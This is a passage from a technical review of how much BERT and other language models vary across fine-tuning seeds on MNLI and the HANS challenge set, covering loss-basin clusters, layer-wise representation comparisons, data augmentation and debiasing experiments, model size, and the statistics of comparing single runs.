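| Test | Larger cluster (88 runs) | Smaller cluster (12 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI matched development set | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
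| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |

The best run in the smaller cluster scored about 16% on the HANS category, but a low score is not enough to tell which cluster a run belongs to. If scores in the larger cluster are roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of its runs would also fall below 16%.

A run's position between the two cluster centres predicted its HANS accuracy better than its cluster alone. The correlation was −0.65 when Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 256 examples, and stronger with 512. It was −0.49 when they clustered on barrier height instead of the convexity gap.

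They also tested sharpness, since many researchers have suggested that models in wide, flat minima generalise better than those in narrow ones. Their measure compares a run's loss with the highest loss they could find within a very small distance of its weights:

sharpness = 100 × (highest nearby loss − loss) / (1 + loss)

Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than the clusters did, so the ridges are unlikely to be a side effect of the low-scoring runs being in narrower minima.

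### The clusters make different mistakes

The larger cluster does better on lexical overlap, but its runs still get 70% of those examples wrong on average. Juneja and colleagues found that the runs with the highest accuracy on the non-entailed constituent examples tended to belong to the smaller cluster, though none of the 100 runs scored above 24% on that category.

They interpret the larger cluster as syntax-sensitive and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. On this view, runs in the larger cluster can identify phrases and clauses, which helps them detect rearranged words but also lets them learn the constituent heuristic, the faulty rule that a sentence entails its own clauses. Runs in the smaller cluster avoid this heuristic only because they never learned to identify constituents.

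This doesn't fully explain the results. Every constituent example also has complete word overlap, so a run that answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped would fail on all the non-entailed ones. The runs in the smaller cluster may react to single words such as "unless" or "said", which a model can do while ignoring word order. Such a run should also reject some hypotheses that do follow. There is some sign of this in McCoy and colleagues' results, where one run rejected 19% of pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran." Juneja and colleagues also found that runs with higher accuracy on the non-entailed examples of a heuristic tended to have lower accuracy on its entailed ones, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

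The clusters predicted accuracy on the subsequence category less well. Juneja and colleagues take this as evidence that the clusters differ in how they handle syntax, not just word position. But no run scored above 14% on that category, so there was little variation to predict.

### How separate the clusters are

The clusters also differ on MNLI, by 0.5 points on average. That is about 50 of the 9,815 answers, but 2.5 times the standard deviation within either cluster. The best run in the smaller cluster scored about 84.2%, so keeping only runs above that score would have excluded the whole cluster. MNLI accuracy therefore gives some information about lexical overlap, although it would not have separated good from bad runs within the larger cluster.

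This seems to conflict with D'Amour and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy in BERT-large. But they appear to have used the overall HANS score. Among the 100 BERT-base runs, those with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do better on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples and worse on the constituent ones, so the two trends would partly cancel out in an overall score.

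Juneja and colleagues argue that the smaller cluster does not just contain runs that trained badly, because the clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI. Every run in the smaller cluster is at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS's lexical overlap cases, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. This difference is small, and the cluster means are further apart on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9). Their better argument is that the smaller cluster does better on the constituent cases, which should not happen if its runs were simply worse.

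The clustering also used losses on the same MNLI validation examples used to measure accuracy, which could exaggerate its link with MNLI accuracy. Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with training-set loss and again found a strong relationship with HANS accuracy.

The ridges do not appear to come from differences in neuron order. Such differences can put a ridge between two equivalent networks, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing its behaviour. But when Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons of different runs, they found that the neurons already matched, as one would expect of models that start from the same pretrained weights.

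The boundary between the clusters is gradual. Runs near the edge of the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one. The ridge also lies only on the straight path between clusters. Juneja and colleagues easily found bent paths from a low-scoring to a high-scoring run along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The HANS loss rose along these paths, so they pass through many models that do as well on MNLI and worse on lexical overlap.

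### Movement between clusters during training

If basins trap runs, a run deep inside one should stay there as training continues. Juneja and colleagues tested this on a different task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models and compared them at three stages. Runs near the boundary of the low-scoring cluster sometimes drifted towards the other cluster, while runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre.

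This suggests that researchers could predict some runs' final cluster early. But the two QQP clusters barely differ on the challenge set, PAWS-QQP, which reorders words to change a question's meaning. Their mean F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 0.436 and 0.424 on PAWS-QQP, and 0.879 and 0.872 on the ordinary QQP test. The gap is 2.4 standard deviations on PAWS-QQP and seven on the ordinary test. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap may not correctly describe how these clusters differ. The experiment is good evidence that runs get trapped, but weak evidence that trapping produces differences as large as those on HANS.

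### Where in the network the runs differ

Interpolation treats a network as a single list of weights, so it can't show where in the network two runs differ. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* uses two methods to compare, layer by layer, the runs that did best and worst on lexical overlap, taking ten of each from the 100 runs.

In model stitching, researchers run an input through the first layers of one model and pass the result to the remaining layers of another. If the combined model still performs well, the second model can use the first one's representations. Researchers often train a small connecting layer to translate between the two models. The researchers comparing these runs left it out because the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons probably match already.

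Stitching two runs together at an early layer reduced MNLI accuracy very little for any pair. Stitching a good run to a bad one past about 75% of the network's depth (roughly the last three layers of BERT-base) reduced accuracy substantially. Stitching two good runs or two bad runs at that depth still reduced it very little.

The second method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations themselves. Researchers feed the same inputs to both models and record one layer of each in matrices A and B, with a row for every neuron and a column for every input. After subtracting each neuron's average, they calculate

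CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / ( ‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two representations are identical apart from a rotation or a change of scale, and near 0 if they are unrelated. CKA also distinguished the good runs from the bad ones in the later layers and not in the early ones.

The researchers conclude that all the runs build similar features in their early layers and differ only in the final layers, in whether they rely on word overlap or syntax. Earlier results from the same 100 models complicate this conclusion. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) took the run with the best lexical overlap accuracy as a reference and tested whether runs with representations further from the reference's also had HANS scores further from its score. It measured the distances between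 representations using only MNLI sentences.

Averaged over all 12 layers, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for the Procrustes distance, and 0.57 for a measure based on correlated directions in the two representations. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible. If only the last three layers were related to HANS accuracy, the average could not exceed 3/12, or 0.25, so earlier layers must differ in relevant ways too. Stitching may miss these differences because they are small enough for the later layers to compensate for.

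CKA can also miss important differences. Ding and colleagues removed directions of variation from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and had to remove 97% of them before the CKA distance exceeded the normal distance between two pretraining seeds. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

None of these measures worked well on a harder case. Ding and colleagues combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds of BERT-medium, a smaller model, and tried to predict accuracy on two stress tests. The best average correlations were 0.24 for antonymy and 0.12 for numerical reasoning. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports a new measure that raises these to 0.41 and 0.20, still too weak to pick out individual runs reliably.

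### Shortcut and syntax in the same model

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found that a single fine-tuned BERT used a shortcut and a syntactic rule together, although the two clusters might suggest that a network learns only one of them. They studied the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. BERT-base has 144 of these. They removed parts of the model while trying to keep its predictions on MNLI unchanged, and repeated this with 12 random seeds.

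With half of the prunable components removed, all 12 reduced models stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one constituent subcase ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One reduced model scored 18.0% on that subcase and 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects, while another scored 50.2% and 19.5%. So even parts of the same model can show the trade-off between lexical overlap and constituents. With 70% of the components removed, the reduced models still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost every non-entailed subcase that Bhaskar and colleagues tested.

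Nine attention heads appeared in all of the reduced models. These models should have had few parts in common if the original model contained separate networks for the shortcut and for syntax. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, which a model needs to do to detect word overlap.

Removing these heads made the model less robust. Its accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 45.4% when one of the nine heads was removed, and to 3.6% when three were removed. Removing three heads lowered MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to detect shared words, then adds heads that use this information to work out the syntax.

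If the 100 runs learned in the same way, a low-scoring run would have added less to the shared shortcut, and intermediate scores would be expected, which fits the gradual boundary between the clusters. But Bhaskar and colleagues studied a model that generalised far better to swapped subjects and objects than any of the 100 runs did, so the comparison is indirect. They obtained similar results with RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters might behave differently.

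### Other models and tasks

Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer than BERT. The ridges between RoBERTa runs were about as high as those between BERT runs, but they didn't divide the runs into groups. RoBERTa also did better on lexical overlap, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters may be a sign of too little pretraining.

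On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, all the substantial ridges involved one of the 48 BERT runs. That run was outside the main basin, yet it scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources (0.576, against an average of 0.537 for the rest, where 1 is perfect).

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in two stages, first training the classifier alone and then the whole network. The first stage has only one minimum, so every run should start the second stage with nearly the same weights. The clusters mostly disappeared, but the distribution of lexical overlap accuracy changed only slightly.

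In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled method to study how ridges form. They paused a training run, copied it, added a little noise to the copy's weights, then continued training both on the same examples in the same order. When they fine-tuned the MultiBERTs on five language tasks, adding the noise earlier led to higher ridges, which supports the idea that the early part of fine-tuning matters most.

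Kwok and colleagues started from checkpoints with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on two inference tasks the longest pretraining led to the highest ridges. OLMo also sometimes became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. These results do not support the suggestion that more pretraining removes the ridges. They did not test on HANS, so their results don't establish whether these ridges separate models that generalise differently.

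### The local-minima conjecture

The evidence supports the conjecture for a minority of the runs. A ridge separates the 12 runs in the smaller cluster from most of the others, and these 12 score much lower on lexical overlap. The other 88 are all in the larger cluster, but their accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points.

Cluster membership accounts for an estimated 29% of the total variance. The variance between the clusters is 0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44, and the average variance within them is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108. Discarding all 12 runs in the smaller cluster would lower the standard deviation only from about 12 points to 11. For most of the runs, different positions in one wide valley explain the variation better than separate valleys do.

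Other parts of the conjecture also need revision. The analysis found two clusters, rather than the many equally attractive minima that McCoy and colleagues proposed. The larger cluster has seven times as many runs as the other and slightly higher MNLI accuracy. The clusters may not be separate minima, since a bent path joins them with almost no rise in loss. Training may still be unlikely to follow that path, in which case the ridge between the clusters would be a barrier in practice.

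It is also unclear whether the ridges cause the differences in behaviour. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) argues that two models with a ridge on the straight path between them must rely on different mechanisms, meaning that they ignore different changes to the input. A ridge could then result from two runs learning different rules. Juneja and colleagues found that the plain distance between two runs' weights also predicted HANS accuracy very well, so distance may matter more than the ridge. Researchers could test this by disturbing MNLI runs at different points in training, as Kwok and colleagues did on other tasks, and checking whether runs separated by a ridge differ more on HANS than equally distant runs in the same basin.

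## Experiments that change the data, the training method or the model size

McCoy and colleagues predicted that training data covering more linguistic phenomena would make BERT runs more consistent. Several groups have since changed the data, the training method or the model and measured HANS accuracy. Most aimed to raise average accuracy, and some report only the average, which can rise while the runs stay as far apart as before. Runs can also become more consistent because they all fail, so consistently good runs require both a higher mean and a lower standard deviation.

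### Adding sentences with the subject and object swapped

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. Pretrained BERT may lack the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it may have that knowledge but be fine-tuned on too few MNLI examples in which syntax affects the answer. If the second explanation is right, adding a few training examples of one construction should also improve accuracy on others.

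They took sentences from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swapped the subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The original sentence became the premise, and the swapped version became a hypothesis that the premise does not entail. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each number of added pairs. The table compares the mean accuracies, in per cent, with those of the original 100 runs.

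| HANS examples | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap, all | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| – prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| – relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| – passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Entailed lexical overlap, all | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
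| Non-entailed subsequence, all | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Non-entailed constituent, all | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The added pairs contained only swapped subjects and objects, but accuracy also rose on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, which supports the second explanation. The models also wrongly rejected more entailed pairs, but their average accuracy across the entailed and non-entailed halves of the lexical overlap category rose from 62% to 75%, so they had become better at telling the two apart. Passives remained hard, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned enough about them in pretraining.

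Min and colleagues plot the individual runs but give no standard deviations. With the added pairs, mean accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rounds to 100%, so it is at least 99.5%. Since no run can score above 100%, the standard deviation of the 15 runs can be at most about 2 points, compared with 17 without the added pairs. Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, therefore removed almost all of the seed's influence on this subcase. The means on the other subcases are too far from 100% to limit the spread this way.

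Min and colleagues also tried other kinds of added examples, with five runs each. If the standard deviation on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples stayed near 12 points, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 5 points. Adding shuffled sentences with random labels gave mean accuracies of 26%, 19% and 35% for the three set sizes, none clearly different from the 28% without added examples. Adding 101 pairs that kept MNLI's original premise and swapped only the hypothesis gave 7%, which seed noise alone cannot explain. But they drew each set only once, so those 101 pairs may have been unusual, and running more seeds would not show whether they were.

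### Data that settle the rule and data that leave it open

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, measured how the training data affect agreement between seeds. They used the question-formation task of McCoy, Frank and Linzen, in which the training questions fit both the correct rule and the rule of moving the first auxiliary. The networks also had to copy statements, whose grammar Qin and colleagues varied. In some statements, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," and in others the extra clause comes at the end.

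In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds for each mixture of statements. All the networks scored 100% on new ambiguous questions. When none of the copied statements had an interrupting clause, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them had one, most seeds learned it.

Mixing the two types made runs disagree. When 10% of the statements ended in the extra clause and the rest were interrupted by it, some runs settled on the correct rule and scored 100% on unambiguous questions, while others settled on the wrong rule and scored 0%. Other runs never settled on a rule, and their accuracy kept swinging during training, much as BERT's HANS accuracy did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

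The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues used only statements with interrupting clauses and changed the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks were stable but applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the correct rule. When 99% of the statements favoured the wrong rule, greater variety in the remaining 1% made the runs settle on the wrong rule.

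More consistent runs are therefore not necessarily better. MNLI resembles the mixed datasets, since most of the relevant pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and a few contradict it. The comparison is loose, because BERT starts with extensive knowledge of English and its HANS scores do not cluster at 0% and 100%. Still, it suggests that adding a few counterexamples could increase disagreement between seeds, and that adding more could then reduce it. The mean of 53% on swapped subjects and objects with 101 added pairs is consistent with this, but Min and colleagues do not report the standard deviation needed to confirm it.

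### Longer training and rare counterexamples

MNLI already contains some counterexamples, and a model may only need longer training to learn them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs instead of the usual three. MNLI accuracy levelled off around epoch 3, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about epoch 10.

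Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailed training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is more than McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted, presumably because the criteria differed. To test whether such pairs explain the improvement, they ranked the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed the highest-ranked ones. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The models also learned the high-overlap pairs late, taking more than 15 epochs to bring the training loss on them close to zero.

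This may explain some of the variation between seeds. A three-epoch run stops while BERT is still learning the pairs that contradict the shortcut, and the seed could affect how much it has learned by then. If that were the main cause, longer training should reduce the variation.

The evidence for this is weak. Tu and colleagues report a mean of 75.8% over five seeds on the lexical overlap category (entailed and non-entailed examples together), with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The original 100 runs had a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of about 6. The mean clearly rose, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a standard error of about 35% of its value, so the spread may not have changed. For HANS as a whole, Tu and colleagues report the same mean (62.5%) in two tables but different standard deviations, 3.4 and 0.2. The category figures make 3.4 more plausible, since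 0.2 would require gains in one category to cancel losses in another almost exactly.

Their method of choosing a checkpoint may also have added variation. They kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the best MNLI score, but MNLI scores hardly change after epoch 3, so small fluctuations could determine whether that was epoch 5 or epoch 15.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one epoch and after six. It took the median of six runs per model, varying both the seed and the learning rate. The medians don't show the spread across runs, and even standard deviations would not separate the effect of the seed from that of the learning rate.

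| Model | Entailed lexical overlap: 1 epoch → 6 epochs (%) | Non-entailed lexical overlap: 1 epoch → 6 epochs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap in accuracy between the two halves. For BERT-base, the gap shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has no gap either. BERT-base's average accuracy across the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the gap shrank mostly because the model answered "entailment" less often. RoBERTa-base's average rose from about 55% to 87%, which is a real gain.

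### Training against a known shortcut

Researchers who know which shortcut to expect can train the model to avoid it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple classifier that saw only measures of word overlap. They then trained BERT together with it. If BERT gives the three labels probabilities p and the simple classifier gives them b, the training loss uses

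p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Suppose the simple classifier gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and the other labels 5% each, while BERT gives all three the same probability. The combined probabilities are then 90%, 5% and 5%. If the right answer is "entailment", the loss is about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for BERT alone, so BERT learns little from the pair. If the right answer is "contradiction", the loss is 3.0. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the simple classifier gets wrong. At test time, BERT is used without the simple classifier.

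Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which gives each training pair less weight the more confidently the simple classifier labels it correctly. This raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points. The combined model reached 67.9% on HANS and lost 1.3 points on MNLI. Two more elaborate versions, in which BERT learns how much to rely on the simple classifier, scored 64.0% and 66.2% on HANS, although Clark and colleagues tuned the second on the test set.

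Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs and suspected that combining models made it worse, but they give no standard deviations. In ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, plain BERT-base had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points on HANS. The 1.3-point difference between the two main methods would therefore mean little unless it came from many runs of each.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gave BERT extra training on "forgettable" examples, roughly those that a model gets right at one point in training and wrong later. It identified these examples with a model that ignores word order. Mean HANS accuracy over five seeds was 70.5%, about 8 points above ordinary BERT, and the best run scored 71.3%. Because the mean is so close to the maximum, the standard deviation can't have been more than about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues'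 plain BERT runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the method raised the mean without clearly reducing the spread.

Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI together with another inference dataset and two paraphrase datasets, an approach that does not target a particular shortcut. Accuracy on the lexical overlap category rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, and its standard deviation fell from 4.9 to 1.9 points. A smaller spread would make single runs more reliable, but with five runs in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference in spread this large about one time in eleven. RoBERTa-base did not benefit overall. Its standard deviation on the subsequence category rose from 1.4 to 4.9 points, with almost no change in the mean.

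In *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021), three other changes to the model failed:

- Encoding the premise and hypothesis separately, to prevent word-by-word comparison, gave HANS scores between 50.7% and 52.8%. Where there were several runs, their standard deviation was at most 0.1 points, so this method failed consistently.
- Adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a network whose original weights stay fixed, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. BERT-large scored 57.2% with adapters and averaged 72.0% without them.
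- A method that removes the features a simple model relies on scored 50.6%. It also lowered MNLI accuracy to 56%, so the model had hardly learned the task.

Bhargava and colleagues ran the adapter and feature-removal experiments only once per model. But ordinary BERT-large runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, so a gap of 15 points is hard to attribute to the seed.

One of their two successes came from training on the MNLI pairs on which the model had low confidence throughout an earlier training run. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on about 25% of the data selected this way, but lost its HANS accuracy when they added another 13%. They found no selection that worked for BERT-base, and they report no spread across seeds for this experiment. Their other success came from using larger models.

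### Why fixes for collapsed runs solve a different problem

Some fine-tuning runs collapse, doing little better than always giving the most common label. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) take standard precautions against this. They follow earlier advice to train for 40 epochs at a low learning rate, which rises gradually over the first tenth of training. The gradual rise keeps early updates small, and the long training gives slow runs time to recover.

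A collapsed run scores poorly on the ordinary test, and a fix succeeds if it makes that score reliably good. The 100 BERT runs already met this standard, even though their HANS scores varied widely.

In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, RoBERTa-large's ordinary test accuracy on the paraphrase task QQP had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and its mean was lower than that of the smaller RoBERTa-base. Precautions against unstable training might help on QQP. The same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on MNLI but 1.6 points on HANS.

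Longer training may help a run that has not yet learned the task, and it may also give a successful run time to learn rare counterexamples. A lower learning rate might change the spread of HANS accuracy across seeds, but stable MNLI scores would not be evidence that it had.

### Larger models

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on MNLI with their own training code. The last two columns give HANS accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation in percentage points.

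| Model | Parameters (millions) | Runs | HANS mean | HANS s.d. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 5 | 50.0 | 0.02 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 10 | 52.3 | 0.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 5 | 51.1 | 0.3 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 5 | 52.0 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 16 | 69.0 | 4.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 3 | 77.8 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 10 | 77.7 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 3 | 82.1 | 1.0 |

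The four smallest models vary little across seeds because all their runs score near chance. The spread is widest for BERT-base, which has begun to rely less on the shortcuts, and appears to narrow again in the stronger models. The difference in spread between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base is unlikely to be due to chance. These two models have nearly the same number of parameters, but RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text, so pretraining on more text may reduce the spread more than increasing model size does. However, the comparison uses only one pretrained checkpoint of each model.

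The effect of model size itself is less clear. Three runs are too few to establish that BERT-large varies less across seeds than BERT-base, and Zhou and colleagues found no such reduction with ten runs of each.

Changing the training software affected accuracy as much as changing the model did. BERT-base averaged 54.0% over three runs (standard deviation 0.8) with a widely used training program. It averaged 69.0% with Bhargava and colleagues' own program, and they attribute none of the gain to the model's design. They suggest that different batch sizes may explain the greater variability. A standard deviation therefore describes a training setup, including the software and its settings, and may not apply to another laboratory's runs of the same model.

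Mosbach and colleagues extended the HANS experiments to much larger models, using OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 training examples from MNLI or RTE, a smaller inference dataset. They either fine-tuned the model or used in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In their main fine-tuning experiments, the model answered "Yes" or "No" through its existing word-prediction layer, so they didn't add a new classifier with random weights.

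Mosbach and colleagues tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS and repeated each experiment with ten different draws of the 16 examples. Average accuracy rose with model size under both fine-tuning and in-context learning, but accuracy still varied widely between runs. With in-context learning on MNLI examples, the 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS in four of the ten runs. When they chose fine-tuned checkpoints by ordinary test accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS.

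These runs differed in which examples the model saw, while the 100 BERT runs all used the same examples. Replacing one of 16 examples changes a far larger share of the training data than replacing one of 392,702, so this spread is not comparable with BERT's. The spread does show that a 30-billion-parameter model can still give inconsistent results on HANS.

In a further experiment with OPT-13B, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random challenge examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. Accuracy on these 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set during training. This fits the finding that answers to HANS examples tend to change together, so accuracy on a few of them helps predict accuracy on the rest.

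### Scores that split into two groups

An average can rise smoothly with model size even if no single run improves smoothly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied tasks on which runs either succeed or fail, with few results in between. If a fraction q of runs succeed with an average score of a, the rest fail with an average of b, and scores vary little within each group, then

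mean = q·a + (1 − q)·b

variance ≈ q(1 − q)(a − b)²

Suppose successful runs score 100% and failed runs score 0%. The standard deviation is then 30 points when 10% of runs succeed, 50 when half succeed, 30 when 90% succeed, and 10 when 99% succeed. If most runs fail, a change that makes success more common will therefore widen the spread until half the runs succeed, then narrow it.

Zhao and colleagues found both effects. In one experiment they used Qwen2.5, a family of language models released in 2024. Repeating the pretraining would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights and continued training. They ran 80 seeds for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%.

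With 5% MMLU questions, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with 10%. More data and a larger model both raised the mean and removed the split.

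In question formation, by contrast, larger models had a wider spread. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, and the seed determined which rule.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they measured the loss, which changes gradually with the model's probabilities, so the groups are not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for the Qwen2.5 runs with 10% MMLU questions (p < 0.001) and for the question-formation runs.

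The 100 BERT runs divide less cleanly on HANS, where the two basins account for less than a third of the variance. But the scores still follow the same general pattern, varying little for the weakest models, widely for BERT-base and less widely for RoBERTa. A single group of runs can also produce this pattern, because scores have little room to vary when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right.

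The Qwen2.5 runs are the most recent of these experiments on language models, but they did not test natural language inference, and many of the differences came from the answer format. The HANS experiments include no model newer than OPT-30B, released in 2022, and for that model they varied the training examples instead of the fine-tuning seed, so they do not show how much current models' HANS scores would vary between seeds.

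## What a robustness score from one run can support

A challenge-set score can be evidence for a claim about an artifact, meaning a particular set of trained weights, or about a procedure, meaning the recipe that produced those weights and could have produced others. "This model accepts most false hypotheses that reuse the premise's words" is a claim about an artifact, while "method A makes BERT more robust" is a claim about a procedure. Sellam and colleagues, who use these terms, count the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function as parts of the procedure.

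One run can support a claim about the model it produced. The non-entailed lexical overlap category of HANS has 5,000 examples, so the standard error of one model's score is at most 0.7 points. A model that scores 16% would score close to 16% on 5,000 new examples from the same templates. One run can also prove that an outcome is possible. The BERT run that scored 55% on this category proves that fine-tuning on MNLI can produce a model with that score.

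A claim about a training procedure covers runs that nobody has trained, and a single score does not show how much those runs would vary. The claim also applies only to the steps that researchers repeated. McCoy, Min and Linzen repeated only fine-tuning in their 100 runs, so their results support no conclusion about BERT's pretraining.

### Comparing single runs when the spread is 12 points

For BERT-base, scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples have a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The calculations below assume that the scores are normally distributed. This can't be exactly true, since no score can fall below zero, but it is close enough for rough estimates. Under a normal distribution, the expected best score in 100 runs is about 58%, and the actual best was 55%.

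Under this assumption, 95% of runs fall within about 24 points of the mean. A researcher who gets 40% from one run can therefore conclude only that the recipe's mean is probably between 16% and 64%. To calculate even this range, the researcher needs the standard deviation from somebody else's repeated runs.

Comparing two runs is harder still, because both vary. The difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 12 × √2 ≈ 17 points, so they will differ by 10 points or more about 56% of the time. If a new method adds 10 points on average, it will still score below the old method in 28% of comparisons that use one run of each.

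The number of runs that each method needs is approximately

n = 2 × ( (z₁ + z₂) σ / Δ )²

where σ is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the true gain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, z₂ is 0.84. With σ = 12 the results are as follows.

| True gain (points) | Runs needed per method |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 91 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 15 | 11 |
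| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 |

The formula assumes that both methods have the same known standard deviation. Researchers who estimate it from their own data need slightly more runs.

Reporting the best of several runs inflates the score. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 18 points here, so plain BERT would appear to score about 46% instead of 28%. Comparing the best of ten runs of a useless method with a single run of the baseline would make the method seem to work. Tuning hyperparameters on the challenge set can have a similar effect, since every new setting is also a new random draw.

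### Two published cases

In the original HANS paper, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reported that BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples was 16%. They gave one figure per model without stating the number of runs or the spread, so each figure may come from a single run. The 16% figure is one standard deviation below the mean of the later 100 runs, and about one run in six would score that low or lower.

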